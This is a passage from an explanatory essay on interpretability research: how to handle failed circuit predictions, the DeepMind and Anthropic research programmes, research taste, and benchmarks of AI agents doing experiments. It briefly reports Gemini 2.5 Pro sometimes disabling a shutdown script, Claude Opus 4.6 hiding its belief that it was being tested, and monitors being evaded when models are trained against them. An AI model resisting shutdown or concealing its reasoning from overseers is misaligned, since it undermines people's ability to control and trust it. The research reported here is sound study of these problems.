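### Narrowing without emptying the claim

A researcher can always make a claim true by removing every input on which it fails, which makes narrowing tempting, but the claim that remains may be worthless. For example, "the IOI circuit explains the sentences that it explains" is true by definition.

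A useful restriction describes the inputs by something the researcher can check before running the model. "The algorithm holds when only one name repeats" is an example. It implies that the algorithm will fail in new templates that repeat both names, which the researcher can test. In the entity-binding work, the claim that models find items by position was narrowed to the beginning and end of a list, and a researcher can see an item's position without looking at the model's answer.

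The "Mary Park" result casts some doubt on the restriction for IOI. Both names repeat in those sentences, yet the model behaves almost as if only one did. A researcher could exclude names that are part of a place name, but with only one such case, that would be another ad hoc exception. The exclusion becomes a real claim if it also holds for, say, "Mary Street" and "the Mary Hotel", but no longer holds when "Mary" is a person again.

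As a rough guide:

| What the experiments show | Response |
|---|---|
| One component, role or edge is wrong, and the corrected version predicts a new result | Amend |
| The claim fails on inputs with a property that the researcher can identify in advance | Narrow |
| The components survive, but a different algorithm explains the old results and the failure | Replace the algorithm |
| The failure is real, small and unexplained, and no rival does better | Leave the claim and report the anomaly |
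| Each correction fixes one failure and predicts nothing | Stop amending, and look for a rival or another problem |

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

The last row raises the question of how long to go on, which Lakatos left open. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the most concrete answer so far when it announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by the progress of that work, including their own, and they list self-repair among the obstacles. The post's contributors also include Bilal Chughtai and Callum McDougall, who led the work on the matrix account and on copy suppression.

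The team now ties each project to a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards making advanced AI safe. The task can be about understanding. Predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively would count. For open-ended projects, the team sets a time limit first and looks for a proxy task at the end. It has fairly strict rules about this:

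- Aim for a clear sign within two weeks that the direction is working, and drop it otherwise.
- Stop every few days to ask what the main idea is.
- When time runs out, talk to somebody outside the project.
- Extend the limit at most once.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on improving how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations. This is the kind of work it wants to avoid, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, so better scores didn't show whether the method was useful. The team learned more by testing a prediction that could fail, which was that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data. Mostly they didn't, and the team gave the method a lower priority, though it still considered it good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

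It also tries the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. They stopped there without examining the model's internals.

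This approach would rule out a lot of circuit work. The team doesn't consider GPT-2 small a generally useful place to explore, because its quirks may not carry over to frontier models, and it wants projects on that model to have a more convincing goal. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, citing Newton and Darwin. That worry is reasonable for a whole field but less persuasive as advice to one researcher with one stubborn anomaly, since most anomalies don't lead to major breakthroughs.

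### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how models work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year, mostly for practical reasons, the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team needs to investigate cases in which models have misbehaved, including cyber exploits against real systems. It also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more without writing their reasoning down.

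In this newer work, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training directly rewards accurate rebuilding but not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. These descriptions are a good source of rival explanations, but each is only a hypothesis.

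Lindsey's team is also less strict about exploration than DeepMind's. According to DeepMind's researchers, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal before producing a result. DeepMind's researchers think this approach works partly because Lindsey's team has excellent taste and gets to study new frontier models first, so there is usually something to find. They don't expect most readers to have those advantages.

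### The case for continuing

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of understanding networks fully. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each printout and can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer all at once how many of their assumptions were wrong. The essay's other main argument is that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

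The essay also disputes that this work lacks feedback. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of circuit faithfulness, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. The essay's main evidence of progress is a method that trains models with very few connections. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't explain any of the MLP blocks. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is impressive, but the essay acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite like for like, because the researchers built new models to be easy to understand rather than explaining an existing one.

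A critic in the comments argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question correctly requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Self-repair and negative heads make that hard in practice too. The critic also asks how the goal differs from the pragmatic one if it is only to be more confident than before. In what may be the better defence, another commenter argues that using a partial signal to correct a model trains it to evade that signal, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

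Newer results could change how hard the ambitious goal looks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model made sense, but 99 to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one of their tests raised the loss by only 2.9%.

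Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it holds up, it weakens one of DeepMind's reasons for changing direction, since superposition was on its list of obstacles. Self-repair was also on the list, and clean neurons wouldn't remove it.

### When to stop

The two programmes disagree about which anomalies are worth solving, but a researcher can use DeepMind's time limits with either. It's reasonable to stop working on a failed circuit prediction when any of these is true:

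- The claim already answers the question that motivated it.
- The remaining explanations would all lead to the same decision.
- The last few amendments absorbed failures and predicted nothing.
- The time limit and its one extension have run out.

The second condition depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to edit the behaviour will care which head is responsible, but this may not matter to someone who wants a monitor that detects when a model is ignoring a repeated name.

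Moving the name and patching the S-Inhibition heads in the "Mary Park" puzzle would take about four hours in total, so both are worth doing even for a researcher who doubts that GPT-2 small matters. If both results are unclear, the pragmatic choice is to publish the 0.23 drop as an open anomaly and move on. But a researcher with the ambitious goal has a good reason to continue, because the most closely studied circuit in the field still gives the wrong prediction for a name that occurs twice.

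## How researchers and AI agents acquire this judgement, and how well they use it

Most of the methods so far depend on guesses. In the "Mary Park" puzzle, the best first experiment changed when one guessed probability moved from 0.8 to 0.5. A researcher with good taste makes better guesses and thinks of rival explanations that a beginner would miss.

### Nanda's account of taste

In 2025 Nanda described taste as a mixture of four things:

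- **Intuition:** the quick feeling that an anomaly matters, or that an explanation is too simple.
- **Conceptual framework:** explicit knowledge, such as how a transformer works and what patching can show, which a researcher can use to support or overrule the feeling.
- **Strategic picture:** a sense of which problems matter to the field, what people have already tried and what would count as new.
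- **Conviction:** enough confidence in an idea to keep going when early results are bad.

The first two matter most when a circuit prediction fails. Nanda judges an experiment partly by feel. He would trust the result of a good one, but can think of many other explanations for the result of a bad one. This is close to informally estimating the expected information from an experiment. Conviction is the risky part, because in his experience people become confident long before their intuitions become accurate.

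Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network, which performs badly at first and needs many varied examples. Feedback on an experiment often arrives within hours or days, but feedback on the choice of a research problem can take months. Somebody who finishes one experiment per working day gets over 200 chances a year to learn whether they chose well, while somebody who finishes a project every four months gets three, all affected by luck. So he expects people to get good at designing experiments well before they get good at choosing problems.

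His advice is mostly about getting more examples and learning more from each one. He suggests writing down what you expect before an experiment, then recording in a research log why it worked or failed, and whether the cause was luck, execution or judgement. A simple way to score the predictions, though not one he prescribes, is to take the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% prediction scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always writes 50% averages 0.25, so a higher average is a bad sign.

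A student can get feedback much faster from a mentor than from a project. Before asking "Should I run experiment A or B?", the student guesses the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. If the guess is wrong, the student finds out what the mentor considered, then restates the reasoning in their own words to check that they understood it. Students can also practise on published papers by predicting the methods and results before reading on, although failed projects rarely get published. The weakness of both methods is that the student learns to predict what the mentor or the field would do, even when that is a mistake.

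This advice comes from one experienced mentor's reflection on his own work and his students'. Nanda says his intuitive recommendations have a decent hit rate, but he gives no count, and nobody has compared students who keep prediction logs with students who don't. The advice is still worth trying because it is easy to follow and the argument about feedback is convincing.

### How scientists respond to surprises

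In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year watching scientists work in four leading molecular biology laboratories, rather than relying on their recollections. He interviewed the researchers and recorded their meetings.

In a 2004 analysis of laboratory meetings by Jonathan Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues, 223 of 417 results contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first suspected the method in 88% of these cases, and became much more willing to revise the theory once further experiments produced the same surprise. Interpretability researchers should follow roughly the same order, checking the method before they revise the circuit claim.

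Dunbar also found that new explanations for an odd result often came from colleagues of the person who got it. They often compared the result with a similar problem in another organism. In two of the laboratories, proteins were sticking to a filter. The laboratory whose members had varied backgrounds solved the problem in a meeting, while the other, full of specialists in the bacterium *E. coli*, spent weeks on it.

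These numbers don't carry over directly to interpretability. Biological materials vary from one attempt to the next, so a biologist who blames the method will often be right. Running GPT-2 small again on the same prompts gives practically the same numbers, which removes one common source of false alarms, but the prompts, the metric or the ablation can still be faulty. The 88% is therefore a poor prior for a circuit anomaly. Dunbar also chose successful laboratories and mostly saw what people brought to meetings. The story about the filter is a single comparison, so it's weak evidence that varied groups choose better experiments. The safest conclusion is that failed predictions are common, even for very good scientists.

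### Agents on circuits with known answers

AI agents can now observe a component, propose what it does and test the proposal. Khan, Kohli and colleagues tried this on 84 small transformers with known circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). They left out the IOI circuit in case the language models had memorized it. The agent received a list of components and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It could test up to three hypotheses per component, and then had to label each component with one of five roles and describe what the whole circuit does.

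| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component roles correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Whole task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role. An agent that always named that role would score 44%.

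People rated the test plans for 17 components. For these, the three strongest models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and most problems arose in later steps. In one case, an agent proposed that an MLP block detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the block at the spam words and ablate one neuron. These interventions could show that the block matters, but not whether it combines information. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code failed.

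The ratings of test plans measure the choice of experiment, though only for one hypothesis at a time, while the headline scores barely measure it. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4's accuracy on whole tasks fell only from 63% to 60%, and Gemini's from 83% to 69%. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It got as many tasks right as the structured agent did with the same model, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others it guessed the task from the examples and never loaded the network.

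An agent that skips the test can misdescribe a harder circuit. Khan and colleagues also gave agents a 10-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, in which some components contain information about the answer but have little effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best at describing whole tasks on the small networks, got seven wrong, mainly because it mistook information that was present for information the model used.

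### Agreement with published circuits

An agent may match a published circuit because the paper was in its training data. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those in six published circuit analyses. The agent did fairly well. They then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments. It correctly listed the name movers, S-Inhibition heads and induction heads, but included two extra heads among the duplicate-token heads. While working as an agent, it had never mentioned recognising the task.

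To find out how much an AI agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. Shuffling wouldn't have changed the accuracy of an agent working only from memory. This agent's accuracy held up until the shuffled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply, so it was using the evidence to some extent. It is hard to interpret why accuracy held up until then, because the agent could have been filling gaps from memory or still detecting the pattern despite the noise.

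A published answer can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. On 150 samples of more varied text, the head gave the previous token its highest attention only 42% of the time, so marking the agent down for disagreeing would have punished a useful observation.

The agent didn't clearly benefit from choosing its own experiments either. A version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well, so these scores measure explanation and recall more than skill at choosing the next experiment.

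### Reading the measurements

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a search problem that is harder to solve from memory. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, the agent had to find the best match among 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. It wrote test sentences, measured which features responded, and submitted one feature. The agents included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3.

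| | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity: responds to the concept and not to similar text | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering: makes the model write about or in the concept | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |

The first row means that the best agent's features ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 96% of the time. The steering gap is much larger, but it is weaker evidence about judgement than its size suggests, because the agents could measure activations during the search but had no way to try steering. Some of the expert features also came from a public list of features known to steer well.

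The transcripts are more informative than the scores. While looking for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that responded at 32.92 to sentences about cats. It then ran a well-chosen test with "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54, and correctly rejected the feature because it detected the letters "cat". But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote a sensible set of matching sentences in three languages, then submitted a feature that responded more to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature about clinical symptoms. Its candidate responded at 70.25 to a medical history that contained no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this response as negligible.

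Running more tests didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 used about half as many test sentences as Opus 5 and fewer than half as many candidate features, but it had the highest overall score, practically level with Opus 5's.

### The most direct test

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came closest to measuring the choice of experiment by itself. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. There are eight machine learning tasks, such as selecting training data, and each run has 40 hours on one GPU. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The score compares how much computing time each side needs:

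$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach it}}$$

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed less than half the computing time of the best experts, and each run cost about one thirtieth as much. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

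So on these tasks, the best model chooses experiments more efficiently than good human researchers. The tasks suit the model because each has a clear score that usually takes under 10 minutes to calculate once an experiment has finished, whereas a circuit anomaly has no score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores.

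The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest humans used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while the humans usually changed one thing at a time. Either habit could have led a researcher to claim, on weak evidence, that Pythia has a separate circuit for rare words.

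### Choosing between rivals

In TasteVal, the agent tries to raise a score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) studied a problem more like the one after a failed prediction, in which the agent must find out which of several rival explanations is true. In a chemistry simulation, the agent has five experiments to identify a reaction's mechanism from 20 possibilities. It chooses the starting amounts of three substances, then sees noisy measurements and how well each mechanism fits them.

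The ten models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Two Gemini models and Opus 4.7 beat both a fixed set of well-spread experiments and a standard optimisation method. A program that simulated every candidate mechanism and picked the experiment with the highest approximate expected information did better than all ten models, so this calculation is still worth doing when there are few enough candidate mechanisms to simulate.

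All ten models were good at updating their beliefs about which mechanisms remained likely, but they differed in whether they could use those beliefs to propose a useful experiment. In one example, two agents had narrowed the list to the same few mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, which would stall it only under the one mechanism that needs an extra molecule of that material. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with how the remaining mechanisms differ.

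Models that scored higher on designing experiments also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.92). This evidence is suggestive at best, because language models assigned the design scores and only one of two human experts clearly agreed with those scores. Kuroki and colleagues also told nine models to go through the steps of good experimental reasoning. The models' written predictions improved, but their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

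### Ranking ideas in advance

Two further tests concern judgement before anyone has run an experiment. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave seven recent papers on language processing to six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for success, estimated the chance of reaching it and ranked the five. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

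Three AI judges found most of the ideas sound, and 194 were also valuable and new. The ranking added little, though a model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been. Kanke couldn't show that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had proposed first. The model's forecasts were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the proposals. The study covered only seven papers, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The models also knew that every experiment would be run, so a careless ranking had no consequences.

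A prediction log should record the size of each effect as well as whether the prediction passed, because a pass or failure can depend on where the threshold was set. In Kanke, four sets of proposals tested the same idea, and all three reviewers thought that all four results supported it. Three sets had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed.

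*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a broader kind of judgement, choosing between two proposals for AI safety research. The correct choice is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. The sample is small enough that each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about which model is best.

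Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Those 18 are a tiny sample, but they are the most like choosing between two experiments on the same anomaly. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question.

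Models can also be too generous. According to *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama-3.3-70B recognised only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. When a researcher asks a model to criticise a planned experiment, the wording of the request is likely to affect the verdict strongly.

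Nanda expects people to learn experiment design before they learn to choose directions, but the models in *IdeaTaste* (2026) were better at choosing directions. Six of them wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers published in 2026. The models often found the topics that people went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches. This may be because topics are easy to extrapolate from published papers, while few papers describe how their authors rejected the approaches that didn't work.

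### Logs for agents

Nanda's advice to write things down can also be built into software. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe a system in which an agent logs every hypothesis with a probability. The agent must attach evidence to change a probability, and it can call a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. On questions about crystal structures, an ordinary planning agent using GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. An agent using the same model with the log did so regularly.

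This makes the reasoning much easier to check, but it doesn't show that the agent reached better answers. No hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 was refuted. As Takahara and Mizoguchi note, the agent may have given high probabilities only to good ideas, or it may not have tested the ideas it favoured hard enough. Human researchers could look for the same pattern in their own logs.

TasteVal gives weak evidence that making predictions helps. In one version, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early, and its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38. The interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no real improvement, and any gain could have come from the extra thinking rather than the predictions.

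*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, an interpretability agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that checks each result and decides whether to send a failure back to the part that writes hypotheses or the part that designs experiments. In Pythia-1B, the agent found that zeroing head 4.1 cut the model's accuracy at reporting what another person believes from 0.86 to 0.34. Zeroing three other heads cut its accuracy at reporting the truth from 0.78 to 0.21. As a sensible control, the agent also checked that the model still handled ordinary text. A researcher with good taste would next repeat the experiment, replacing the heads' outputs with something less disruptive than zero. The published comparisons score how reliably the system runs experiments and how good its hypotheses are, but not how often it sends failures back to the right part.

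### Can taste be written down?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that much of a scientist's skill is tacit. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A physicist can write a formula for how far to turn the handlebars at a given speed and lean, but cyclists don't know it, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. He thought scientists pass on tacit knowledge through apprenticeship, in which the student copies a master though neither can state all the rules.

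In the early 1970s, Harry Collins, who described the experimenter's regress, studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded using written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one.

The results on AI agents give some support to this view. In the chemistry study, explicit instructions improved what the models wrote but did not measurably improve how often they were right. The researchers in TASTE agreed in their preferences only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. After they discussed them in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgements people felt strongly about. Each person's judgements were compared with those of the other pair, so people weren't simply giving in to the person they had talked to. But a judgement that experts share only after discussion and filtering is hard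 to turn into a rule, or even an answer key.

Some parts of research taste are easy to score. TasteVal measures one part in GPU hours, and models have improved on it quickly. Human applicants are being scored too. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants to an AI safety fellowship took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. A score like this is useful if it predicts who will do good research. Whether it predicts whom mentors will pick is a weaker test of its usefulness.

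The two views are more compatible than they look. Polanyi's argument is about what people can put into words, but a neural network can learn from examples and feedback instead, which is how Nanda thinks people learn taste too. The network still needs a reliable signal about which choices were good. This fits the results fairly well, because models have done best where each result gets a clear score and worst where the only standard is expert opinion. A model that learns this way could acquire good taste and be no better than Polanyi's cyclist at explaining it, which would make its choices hard for people to check.

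None of these tests starts from a circuit claim whose prediction has just failed, but building one that does looks feasible. A researcher could take the small transformers with known circuits and write a claim about each with one deliberate mistake, in a component, its role, the algorithm or the range of inputs. The agent would then be shown a prediction that fails because of that mistake. Some cases should instead have a correct claim and a faulty ablation. The score would be the computing time the agent needs to find the fault, and human researchers could take the same test.
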